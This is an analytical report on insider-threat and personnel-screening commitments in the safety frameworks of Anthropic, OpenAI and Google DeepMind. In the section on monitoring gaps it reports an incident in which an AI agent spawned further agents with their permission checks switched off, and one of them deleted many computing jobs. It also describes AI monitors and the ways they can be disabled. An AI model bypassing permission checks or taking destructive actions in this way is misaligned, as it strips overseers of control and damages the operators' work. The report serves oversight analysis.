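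Habryka replied that Karnofsky's reading was unusual, and that he had asked between 5 and 15 people, many with some background in cybersecurity. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would raise the number of sophisticated insiders from the 50 to 100 others had assumed to between 2,000 and 3,000. Karnofsky disagreed because he did not think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights.

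Habryka then pointed out that the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights", rather than authorised access to the weights. A data-centre manager might have physical access to such a system without permission to open the weights.

Karnofsky conceded that he had been thinking of authorised access and did not know why the footnote used different words. He now took ASL-3 to cover partners' employees who can reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he did not know all the details. The disagreement was now about whether Anthropic had kept its promise rather than what it had promised.

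On that question, another commenter described Nitro, hardware that Amazon designed so that none of its staff can read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited physical access to a machine have a long history of defeating such protections.

Habryka has the better argument about the wording. The footnote is attached to the phrase "internal employees", and Anthropic covered partners under a separate heading, where it promised to document how models in the partners' data centres would meet the same criteria. But he did not show that anyone could have taken the weights. Neither the number of regions where Claude is available nor an assurance from Anthropic is much evidence of how well a particular machine resists tampering.

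Habryka suggested that Anthropic explicitly exclude the major cloud providers, choose a word other than "insider", or at least define it. Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version, and that he had come to doubt whether the policy should contain so much specific detail. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In a comment quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka called the old version "obviously unworkable" and wrote that Anthropic should never have published it.

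## What does Anthropic say about staff since its 2026 rewrite?

Since February 2026, Anthropic has recommended that all AI developers guard against even their most privileged insiders once models can automate AI research. It has not promised to meet that standard unilaterally. The weight-security controls listed in its Risk Reports restrict and record what employees do, but they don't include background checks.

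### Where the detail went

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next safety level. Anthropic gave up that approach in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

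Anthropic now spreads its statements about security over four documents:

- The Responsible Scaling Policy contains recommendations for the whole industry and a summary of the company's own plans.
- The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for improving its protections.
- Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, describe the protections already in place.
- The Frontier Compliance Framework deals with California's SB 53.

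The policy no longer defines the ASL-3 Security Standard, but Anthropic still uses the name for its existing protections. The exclusion of insiders with weight access, which dates from May 2025, now appears in the Risk Reports.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps version 3.0's passages on insiders unchanged, but the revisions changed when those passages apply and which employees may read an unredacted Risk Report.

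California's SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow the framework it publishes under that law, which is a separate document from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Breaking a promise that appears only in the policy would therefore not necessarily violate that requirement. A false statement in the policy or in a Risk Report could still be unlawful under SB 53's separate rule on misleading statements.

### Two standards for the same insiders

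The policy centres on a table in which, for each dangerous capability, one column summarises Anthropic's plans and another sets out what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The columns' coverage of insiders differs most in the row for "automated R&D in key domains", which covers models that could do the work of large teams of top researchers.

In its column of recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says a developer should make a strong argument that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" could not use that access to make a catastrophe much easier to cause. The developer would probably need an internal usage policy, backed by some combination of compartmentalisation, controls and monitoring strong enough to stop anyone from getting around it, including contractors, the most privileged engineers and the chief executive.

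The recommendation therefore covers engineers who can read the weights, although Anthropic's own security standard has excluded them since May 2025. Anthropic does not suggest screening them, which is reasonable because the recommendation assumes that the insider is malicious and any screening has already failed. Including the chief executive is harder to put into practice, because two-party approval gives little protection if the chief executive can dismiss the second party.

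The policy comes closest to recommending screening when it discusses theft. In the same row, Anthropic expects adequate protection to mean security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", and it expects the same for models that could help design novel chemical or biological weapons. RAND's list for SL4 includes a reliability programme for people with direct access to weights, but a developer could aim for SL4 without adopting one.

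Anthropic's own plan for automated R&D is to reach an "eyes on everything" state. It would keep logs of all critical AI-development activities and use AI to search them for problems, including "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". This goal is partly checkable, because a critical activity with no log would show that Anthropic had not reached that state. However, Anthropic decides which activities are critical.

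The plan is also much weaker than the recommendation. If the engineer copied the weights, the log would record it and an AI system might raise the alarm within minutes, but by then she could have sent the file to someone else. To meet the recommendation, a developer would have to stop her or make sure that she could do little harm with the copy.

Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the industry recommendations. It accepts them as a constraint in two situations, both of which involve a model that crosses the automated R&D threshold:

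- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument along the lines of the recommendations and delay its work as needed.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and again delay if necessary.

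*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recommends protection against insiders, up to and including the chief executive, and names the security level SL4, but these are among the recommendations that Anthropic has not promised to follow. Anthropic has no obligation to meet the recommendation on insiders in a close race against even one careless competitor, and it considers such a race likely enough to prepare for.

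### Has the recommendation on insiders taken effect?

Anthropic would consider the automated R&D threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if there were a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The second case would require progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation would also have to be a plausible cause of much of the increase, and the trend would have to look likely to speed up further.

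A doubled rate means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

The July revision clarified that AI could greatly speed up research without meeting the second test. If other factors slowed progress as much as AI sped it up, the overall rate would stay the same and Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. A company could therefore depend on AI for most of its research, with the access that involves, before the recommendation on its insiders applied.

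In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was significantly speeding up its research but did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). When it later released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers".

Those judgements may be out of date. On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. If that part was the automated R&D threshold, the recommendation on insiders now applies to Anthropic's own models. At the end of the month, Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with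 "our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

### What the Risk Reports say about staff

An appendix on weight security in Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten "notable" current controls, several of which limit what an employee can do. These include the two-party approval and the limits on outgoing data that Anthropic had reported in May 2025. Under other listed controls, only devices that Anthropic manages and has explicitly approved can log in to systems that contain weights, and people with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The report also describes security monitoring of Anthropic's servers and devices, which is meant to catch outside attackers and "malicious human insiders".

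None of the ten controls concerns who the employees are. The same report says that customers must have at least a Secret government clearance to use Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Anthropic may well screen its own engineers, since it calls the list notable rather than complete, but it makes no testable claim about this in the report.

In the report, Anthropic also gives a new reason for leaving out employees with weight access. In May 2025, it argued that the dangers behind ASL-3 did not warrant protection against these employees. In February 2026, it wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both reasons could be true. But if Anthropic could not stop such insiders in February 2026, it probably could not have stopped them nine months earlier, when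 it removed them from the standard. This makes it more plausible that Anthropic narrowed the standard because it could not meet it. It is not proof, particularly because Anthropic was describing insiders and state attackers together.

Anthropic published its second report, also titled *Risk Report* (2026), on 14 August. It covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), by the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, covers the second report in enough detail to compare it with February's.

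| Subject | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-security controls | Ten | The same ten |
| Text withheld about them | A note on two-party approval | Caveats on six of the ten, without saying which six |
| Share of internal AI activity that automated monitors check | At least 10 percent of code edits and commands, for over 90 percent of employees | From all of some kinds of traffic to 0.02 percent of others |
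| Flagged cases that researchers review each week | About 20 | About 50 |
| Gaps Anthropic admits | A small minority of employees had opted out | Monitors miss some use of AI agents, and there are simple ways to disable them |

The withheld caveats make the list of controls much less useful as evidence. Suppose someone learned that an engineer had opened the weights without a colleague's approval. In February, that would have counted against Anthropic's description, unless the one withheld caveat allowed for it. Since August, any of six withheld caveats might allow for it. Anthropic says that its February report disclosed every redaction, so the other caveats were probably not in that report. They could reflect new weaknesses or just a franker account of old ones.

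Anthropic again left sophisticated insiders out of scope in August. It added that no frontier developer currently meets the bar of stopping them and the most capable states, as ai.rud.is reports. That includes Anthropic, and the statement is better evidence about its own security than about its competitors', which it presumably knows less about. Anthropic also expects weight theft to become more attractive as it closes off other ways of getting its models' abilities without safeguards. That would also increase what a thief might offer an employee.

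### Gaps in monitoring

The monitors in the table look for misbehaviour by AI models. They also matter for staff because employees now do much of their work through AI agents, and an engineer who wanted to move the weights could tell an agent to do it. In February, some employees had opted out of this monitoring, for example because they worked with users' private data. Anthropic's separate security monitoring presumably still applied to them.

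The August report describes an incident involving an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this against. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, but its offline monitoring still does not cover all employees or all activity on sensitive clusters.

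That falls short of "eyes on everything". The account does not suggest that the employee meant any harm, but an employee who did would have benefited from the same gap. Companies rarely volunteer such admissions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewer thezvi, who was initially sceptical of the reports, now thinks they reveal a lot that Anthropic did not have to disclose, provided it has not silently left out the worst.

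### Keep the practice or report the change

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, when a Risk Report describes a protection that is in place or due shortly, Anthropic will either act as described or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It should also make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk.

This turns a description of present practice into a limited commitment. Anthropic could stop requiring a second employee's approval, but its policy would require it to report the change, normally in the next Risk Report. However, Anthropic decides which deviations are noteworthy enough to report. Reports may also be six months apart, and since July each need only cover events up to a cutoff date, which can be as much as 30 days before publication. If Anthropic dropped the rule just after a cutoff, the public might not find out for about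 seven months.

In the policy's company column, Anthropic says it will maintain "equally or more robust measures over time", including security controls, for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says in a footnote that this column only summarises commitments from elsewhere and should not be read as adding any. Without that footnote, the sentence would stop Anthropic from weakening two-party approval unless it had an equally good substitute. The nearest equivalent elsewhere in the policy is the rule about keeping a practice or reporting the change, which gives Anthropic more freedom.

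Employees who can read the unredacted report are best placed to notice a deviation. Under version 3.0, all staff with "regular clearance" could read it, though the policy does not define that status. Since July, Anthropic has promised to share the full text with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with the rest of the regular-clearance staff. It explained that some information was sensitive enough to need "greater internal compartmentalization", especially as the company grows. The restriction is an insider-risk control, because fewer people can now leak the details of Anthropic's defences, but it also reduces the number who can compare those details with what happens in practice.

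### Goals in the Roadmap

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security that the company does not yet have. The two relevant goals that the policy summarises are the "eyes on everything" logging and a set of "moonshot" research projects that look for unconventional ways to protect against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic (2026) reported on 2 April that it had chosen two such projects and begun work on them. Neither goal, as the policy describes it, involves screening staff.

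In the policy's introduction, Anthropic describes Roadmap goals as public goals against which it will grade its progress, "not hard commitments", although both goals look binding because they begin with "We will" in the policy's company column. Anthropic may change the goals, but it says it will strive not to lower one simply because it cannot reach it.

Public grading can still be informative if a goal is precise. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives an example from an area other than security. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method by 1 January 2027 that found at least as many ways around its safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounty programme. It recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026 and described the comparison it had run. A similar goal for staff might be to log every session in which someone opens the weights and publish the share of sessions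 with no log.

Anthropic redacts parts of the public Roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections, but gives all full-time employees the full version of these security goals. Fewer employees receive the unredacted account of how well its present controls work.

### The contractors who obtained an API key

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. According to ai.rud.is's account of the August report, the key worked for several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody accessed weights or customer data.

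That same month, Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that a group had gained access to Mythos Preview, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. This may be the same incident, since the month, the model and the route through a vendor all match.

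An API key lets someone use a model without giving them access to its weights. They send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back, while the weights stay on the servers. Anthropic can log the requests, filter them and cancel the key, as it did here. If the contractors had copied the weights, cancelling the key would not have stopped them from using the model.

The difference is not absolute, because a competitor can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on that model's answers. In its August report, Anthropic treats roughly 10,000 transcripts as the minimum for doing this successfully. Filters can also fail. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the vendors that collect human feedback for Anthropic. About 50,000 people worked with the models through those vendors, and only the vendors had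 vetted these workers.

That is a rare public statement about who screens people working on Anthropic's models. The people it covers had no access to the weights, so the background-check measure in the EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed, would probably not apply to them.

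## What does OpenAI say about screening its staff?

Since May 2026, OpenAI has said publicly that its employees and contractors "are screened", a claim Anthropic has never made in its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI does not explain what the screening examines, whether it is repeated, or whether access to model weights depends on the result. Its earlier statements were mostly about how many people could reach the weights and how they logged in.

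### Unspecified safeguards, 2023 to early 2025

In a statement for the UK AI Safety Summit of November 2023, OpenAI wrote that it was "continuing to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect its unreleased model weights. "Insider threat safeguards" could refer to many measures, including background checks and alerts for large downloads.

The following month, OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a beta. OpenAI promised to harden its security against theft if a model reached "high" risk before safeguards, or if it forecast that one would. It said this "might require" steps that concern staff, including "immediately restricting access to a limited nameset of people" and a "strict approval process" for access while the risk lasted.

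OpenAI did not commit to keeping a list of names, which would be easy to check against an access log. It could have kept its promise by hardening its security in some other way, especially as its own security team would assess what was needed. Nor did it explain how an employee would get onto such a list, and having the right job might have been enough. The beta contains nothing about screening staff, training them in security or monitoring what they do.

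OpenAI wrote in the framework that employees would be able to see the reports and decisions made under it, "with redactions as needed given internal compartmentalization of research work". So by the end of 2023, OpenAI had publicly said that it kept some research from its own staff. This limits what a dishonest employee can learn, even if the company doesn't know who is dishonest.

OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, a progress report for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, did not mention screening. It repeated OpenAI's phrase from 2023 almost word for word, but said the company "had made" significant investments in insider threat safeguards, rather than that it was continuing to make them. It also mentioned "strict access controls" for training environments and valuable algorithmic secrets.

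In the update, OpenAI listed "restricting access to trusted users" among its ways of containing a dangerous model. The phrase seems to summarise a passage in the beta about restricting deployment to trusted users, meaning customers, so it is probably not a statement about screening engineers.

### The security appendix of April 2025

OpenAI became much more specific in version 2 of the framework. An appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists security practices for models with "High" capability, such as a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Several of them restrict staff:

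- OpenAI limits access according to a person's job and need to know, and regularly audits and reviews all access.
- Employees log in with multi-factor authentication from devices that the company manages. Access "must be logged and reviewed".
- Access to models must be "strictly limited" and "may require additional approvals".
- Changes to critical infrastructure "should undergo multi-person approval and review".

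None of these practices involves finding out anything about the person. OpenAI committed in the appendix to continue vetting "third-party suppliers and software libraries", but it made no equivalent commitment there about the people it hires.

The security practices on the list seem best read as commitments. OpenAI introduced them with "We will require", and the main text makes "security controls meeting High standard" a requirement and refers to this list for the standard. However, OpenAI titled the whole appendix "Illustrative safeguards, controls, and efficacy assessments" and warned readers not to treat the safeguards as definitive. The condition attached to the practices has been met, since OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) confirms that the company had assessed GPT-5.6-Sol as High for cybersecurity.

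A binding list can still contain weak commitments. OpenAI says access "may require additional approvals", so it would not break this commitment if an engineer opened the weights without one. The logging rule is firmer, because an unlogged session would break it.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called version 2 an improvement but complained that its sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The same complaint applies to insiders, because OpenAI wrote that its practices protect against "external and internal adversaries" without specifying which internal adversaries it expected to stop. Anthropic acknowledged that its standard did not cover an engineer who could already reach the weights. OpenAI's appendix excludes no one but promises no particular result, so a theft by that engineer would not prove that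 OpenAI had failed to do what it said.

The omission of screening matters most for models that speed up AI research, because security controls are the only safeguard OpenAI requires for a model as useful to its researchers as a capable mid-career assistant. OpenAI requires both security controls and safeguards against misuse for models that pose a biological or cyber threat at the High level.

The level above High is called Critical. Under Version 2, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be good enough. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI said the stricter controls included isolated testing environments, restricted network access,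 stronger protection and encryption of the weights, more monitoring and sandboxed execution. Most of these constrain the model, and none concerns who may work on it, though OpenAI may have introduced other controls that it did not list.

### "Personnel … are screened"

The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May 2026, includes a table of security measures. The table's row on insider threats begins, "Personnel (employees and contractors) are screened and subject to regular training."

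The EU's Code of Practice asks for background checks only on people who have or might obtain access to unreleased weights. OpenAI's sentence has no such limit, and it includes contractors. Read literally, it covers a receptionist as well as the engineer who adapts models for new uses.

A freelance engineer with a desk in OpenAI's office is plainly a contractor, but someone employed by an outside data-labeling firm may or may not be. It is also unclear from the sentence who does the screening. OpenAI could rely on a vendor's own checks, as Anthropic did for the roughly 50,000 people who gave feedback on its models, and arguably still describe the vendor's workers as screened.

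The sentence leaves open what the screening consists of. "Screened" could mean that a vetting firm interviewed the engineer's former neighbours and checked her bank statements, or that someone confirmed her identity and looked for a criminal record. Most of the row follows the Code's insider measures, which are background checks, training, sandboxes for models and checks for tampering with training data. OpenAI kept the training and the sandboxes, left out the tampering checks, added monitoring, and replaced "background checks" with "screened".

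The sentence doesn't show whether OpenAI adopted background checks or an equivalent measure, which the Code allows in their place, because "screened" could describe either. OpenAI may have chosen the word only because it wanted a short one for a process with several parts.

OpenAI also does not state how often it screens staff. The word "regular" describes the training, not the screening. The sentence would be true even if OpenAI screened people only once, before they started work, and never again, including when someone moved from a sales job to a team that handles weights.

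Finally, OpenAI does not say whether the screening results affect any decision, so a company that checked everyone and ignored the results could make the same statement. OpenAI probably does use the results, since it would have little reason to pay for checks it ignored. RAND's SL3 list includes more extensive screening for people with access to weights or sensitive systems, but OpenAI's sentence does not indicate that these people are checked more strictly than other staff.

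The sentence describes OpenAI's current practice and does not say that OpenAI will screen people in the future. It is still easier to check than anything OpenAI had previously published on insiders, because one contractor who was never screened would make it false. But very little screening would be enough to satisfy it.

### Approval, access reviews and monitoring

OpenAI's other statements about staff in the 2026 framework are uneven. Some are firmer than those of April 2025, and others are looser.

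| Control | December 2023 | February 2025 | April 2025 (security appendix) | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing on staff | Employees and contractors "are screened" |
| Training | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | "Regular training" |
| Approval of access | A "strict approval process", as a possible step | "Strict access controls" | "May require additional approvals" | "Multi-party approval", as an example |
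| Access reviews | Nothing | Nothing | All access "regularly audited and reviewed" | Access controls "subject to regular review" |
| Monitoring of staff | Nothing | Nothing | Access "must be logged and reviewed" | "Internal monitoring for anomalous activity" |

OpenAI writes that it protects unreleased weights with access controls, "e.g., multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval, and detailed logging". This is stronger than "may require", since it presents multi-party approval as something the company already uses. But OpenAI lists it only as an example of a control and does not claim that every route to the weights requires it. The engineer might need a colleague's approval to copy the weights but not to run an experiment on them. Anthropic's step-by-step description of its two-party control is much more informative.

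OpenAI says it limits access to the weights through an interface to "authorized personnel", with access controls that are "subject to regular review". The Code expects a review at least every six months, but "regular" could mean every two years. In April 2025, OpenAI committed to reviewing all access, which would include checking whether each engineer still needed it. The later statement refers to access controls instead, so a review could cover only the software and not consider who still needs access.

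In the same row of the table, OpenAI writes that the "provisioning of access may be monitored and logged", which is the loosest wording in the section on security. Provisioning is the step at which someone receives permission, so its log would show who gave the engineer access and when. An investigator checking whether OpenAI had screened people before giving them access would need that record, but OpenAI doesn't commit to keeping it. OpenAI is firmer about access once it has been granted, which it says is "rate limited and subject to monitoring", though it gives no figure for the limit.

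OpenAI writes that it uses "internal monitoring for anomalous activity" to identify potential risks early. This presumably includes monitoring employees, since it appears in the row on insider threats, directly after the sentence about personnel. But the next sentence is about sandboxing models, so the monitoring could be partly or mainly of AI systems. OpenAI doesn't define anomalous activity or say what happens after an alert, and a company with only one automated alarm on one server could truthfully make the same statement.

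OpenAI introduces the whole table as a "non-exhaustive list" of its measures, so it may have others. This caveat does not weaken the items listed.

### Which framework carries legal weight?

OpenAI now has two frameworks. It describes the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. It says the Frontier Governance Framework sets out the relevant parts of that approach in a public document for "specific regulatory obligations".

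Those obligations come from California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The Frontier Governance Framework is the document that SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish and follow. Under the Code, it is the public summary of a fuller framework that goes to the AI Office. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for the obligations in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for those in the EU.

The claim about screening therefore appears in the document with more legal weight. "Are screened" only describes a practice, but the law partly makes up for this weak wording by obliging OpenAI to comply with its framework. If OpenAI stopped screening contractors and left the sentence in place, it would risk penalties in California.

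Some of OpenAI's stricter access rules, such as the requirement that several people approve changes to critical infrastructure, appear in the Preparedness Framework but not in the 2026 Frontier Governance Framework. If OpenAI let one engineer make such a change alone, it would contradict its own policy without necessarily breaking the Frontier Governance Framework, which is the one California enforces. There is a fairly weak legal argument that the 2026 document incorporates the older one, because OpenAI writes there that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices". But OpenAI explicitly refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment, and does not do the same for security.

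A false claim in either document could still violate SB 53's separate ban on misleading statements. OpenAI's confidential reports to the AI Office may also describe the screening more precisely.

OpenAI can change the wording, but it promises to publish any material change to the Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days, with reasons, and to assess the framework at least once a year. Its legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are required. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) describes only one change, a September edit to the framework's web page that removed a loading indicator and reformatted the title. The Preparedness Framework also seems to have stayed at version 2, since OpenAI was still applying that version's definition of a Critical cyber capability in August 2026.

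### The engineer arrested in October 2026

Four months after OpenAI published its claim about screening, it found a recording device in one of its conference rooms, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The device, found on 30 September, was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI identified one of its engineers, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, as the person who had planted it, and went to the FBI. Agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him.

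The criminal complaint alleges that cameras recorded him near the room about half a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it. The room had no camera until OpenAI found the device and installed one, which the FBI says filmed him entering and checking behind the television. He had also allegedly used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars.

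On 6 November he pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. His lawyer had earlier called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*).

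Prosecutors allege that the former OpenAI engineer was in contact with the Saudi royal family, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, and that a Saudi military official bought the tickets on which the engineer's wife and son left the United States. The defence says the official is her brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem.

The engineer is not charged with espionage. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," when ordering the engineer's release on a $1 million bond. Prosecutors then asked the court to send him back to jail. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December.

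OpenAI said it had "no indications of this individual inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating model weights". The statement began with "At this time", and the FBI was still investigating. The word "inappropriately" leaves open whether his job gave him any legitimate access, though he worked on the product team. The absence of indications is decent evidence that he took nothing if OpenAI logs every session in which someone opens the weights, but weaker evidence if some routes go unlogged.

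The case does not establish that OpenAI's screening failed. He has not been convicted of anything, and even if he is guilty, there may have been nothing for a thorough check to find when he joined in July 2025. An ordinary commercial check would not have covered foreign contacts. An investigator who did look into them might reasonably have approved him, because a foreign citizen can have ordinary reasons for dealing with officials of his own country. If the contacts began or changed after OpenAI hired him, only a repeated check could have detected this, and OpenAI does not claim to repeat its checks.

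The case reveals somewhat more about monitoring. Prosecutors think the device was installed around 28 September, so OpenAI would have found it quickly, within about two days. But if the complaint is right, the engineer had been visiting a restricted area for weeks and searching for information about meeting rooms, and both activities left records. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI noticed the pattern before the device was found. Monitoring "for early identification of potential risks" ought to catch that kind of behaviour, although it is not strange in itself for an engineer to look up meeting rooms.

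If either side introduced his personnel file at a trial, it could be better evidence about screening than anything OpenAI has published. The file might show what the company checked before hiring him and whether it ever checked again. If it showed that OpenAI had still not screened him when it published its framework in May 2026, the framework's sentence about personnel would have been false at the time.

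## What does Google DeepMind say about background checks?

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mentions background checks in two passages. The first gives them as an example of what a higher level of security "may include", and the second lists them among the "baseline controls" that Google already has. The second is more informative because it describes current practice, but it is easy to miss at the end of a section on releasing models.

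### Access limits in 2024

Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. Its framework sets Critical Capability Levels, which are thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm unless the developer adds protections. In version 1.0, published on 17 May 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) described five levels of weight security, numbered 0 to 4. Staff were already part of the framework, as people whose access the company might restrict:

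- At level 2, nobody outside "the core research team" could open the weights alone, except where the business needed it.
- At level 3, developers who could still open the weights alone would have to use tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging.
- At level 4, the weights would be "generally not accessible to humans, even non-unilaterally".

These measures were specific enough that an access log could have shown that someone outside the core research team had opened the weights alone without an exception. At level 4, an engineer who adapts models could not normally have read the weights even with a colleague's approval. But none of the levels involved vetting the engineer.

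Google DeepMind also did not specify which level a given model needed, leaving that for a later version. It wrote that if a model neared a threshold before the right protections were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or add other protocols. Without an assigned level, an outsider could not tell what "ready" meant.

### RAND's levels replace the list

In version 2.0, published on 4 February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) assigned a security level to each threshold but replaced its own list of measures with RAND's levels. The new version no longer included the rules about the core research team and special workstations.

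Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommended the assigned levels as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply" and added that some of the company's own practices might exceed them.

Google DeepMind recommended only SL2 for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model at that level. The recommended minimum therefore did not cover an employee who wanted to steal a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind recommended levels that cover insiders, SL3 and SL4, only for models that could greatly accelerate or automate AI research.

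Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) on 22 September 2025, which kept RAND's security levels. Its examples of ways to protect weights from theft by people who would misuse them are identity and access management and stronger protection for the interfaces through which people reach unreleased weights. These examples again concern what people can do rather than their backgrounds.

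### What Security Level 2+ adds

Version 3.1 followed on 17 April 2026 and was still the latest version listed on Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* page in late July. A staff member of the research organisation GovAI notes in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that it was the first version to appear without a press release.

The new version introduced Security Level 2+, which takes RAND's SL2 as its baseline and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. Google DeepMind gives six examples of the added measures, two of which concern staff directly: "dedicated insider risk teams" and "background checks and ID verification for personnel with sensitive access". The other four are checking training data for tampering, handling untrusted inputs in sandboxes, testing defences against simulated well-resourced attackers,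 and searching for intruders with a response team available around the clock.

| A model that could | Level in version 2.0 | Level in version 3.1 | Measures on staff that version 3.1 gives as possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | RAND SL2 | 2+ | Insider-risk teams, background checks, identity verification |
| Help with severe cyberattacks | RAND SL2 | 2+ | The same |
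| Manipulate people in ways that cause large-scale harm | No such threshold | 2+ | The same |
| Substantially speed up AI progress | RAND SL3 | 3 | Those of 2+, and preventing anyone from opening the weights alone |
| Fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams | RAND SL4 | 4 | Those of 2+ and 3, and isolating the weights |

Google DeepMind stops at level 2+ for weapons because it thinks the people who would gain most from the model's help have few or moderate resources. It considers them unlikely to steal weights as capably as the attackers RAND assigns to SL3. This is plausible for a small extremist group trying to break in from outside, but less convincing for insiders, whom RAND also places at SL3, because an employee with access doesn't need many resources. Google DeepMind seems to recognise this, since it added insider measures to SL2.

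"Personnel with sensitive access" is narrower than RAND's SL3 measure, which covers all employees. It is also vaguer than the EU Code of Practice, which covers anyone who has or might reasonably obtain access to unreleased weights. "Sensitive access" could include a network administrator who can grant himself permission to read the weights, or it could mean only people who already have that permission. "Personnel" probably includes contractors, but Google DeepMind does not define it. Google DeepMind also does not explain what a check examines, whether checks are repeated, or what happens if the result is bad.

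Even a precise description would commit the company to little, because Google DeepMind writes that the additional measures "may include, for example" the items on its list. Each item is therefore optional, and Google DeepMind could choose measures that aren't on the list. If Google had an insider-risk team but had never checked the background of anyone with access to model weights, it could still describe its security as Level 2+ without contradicting the framework.

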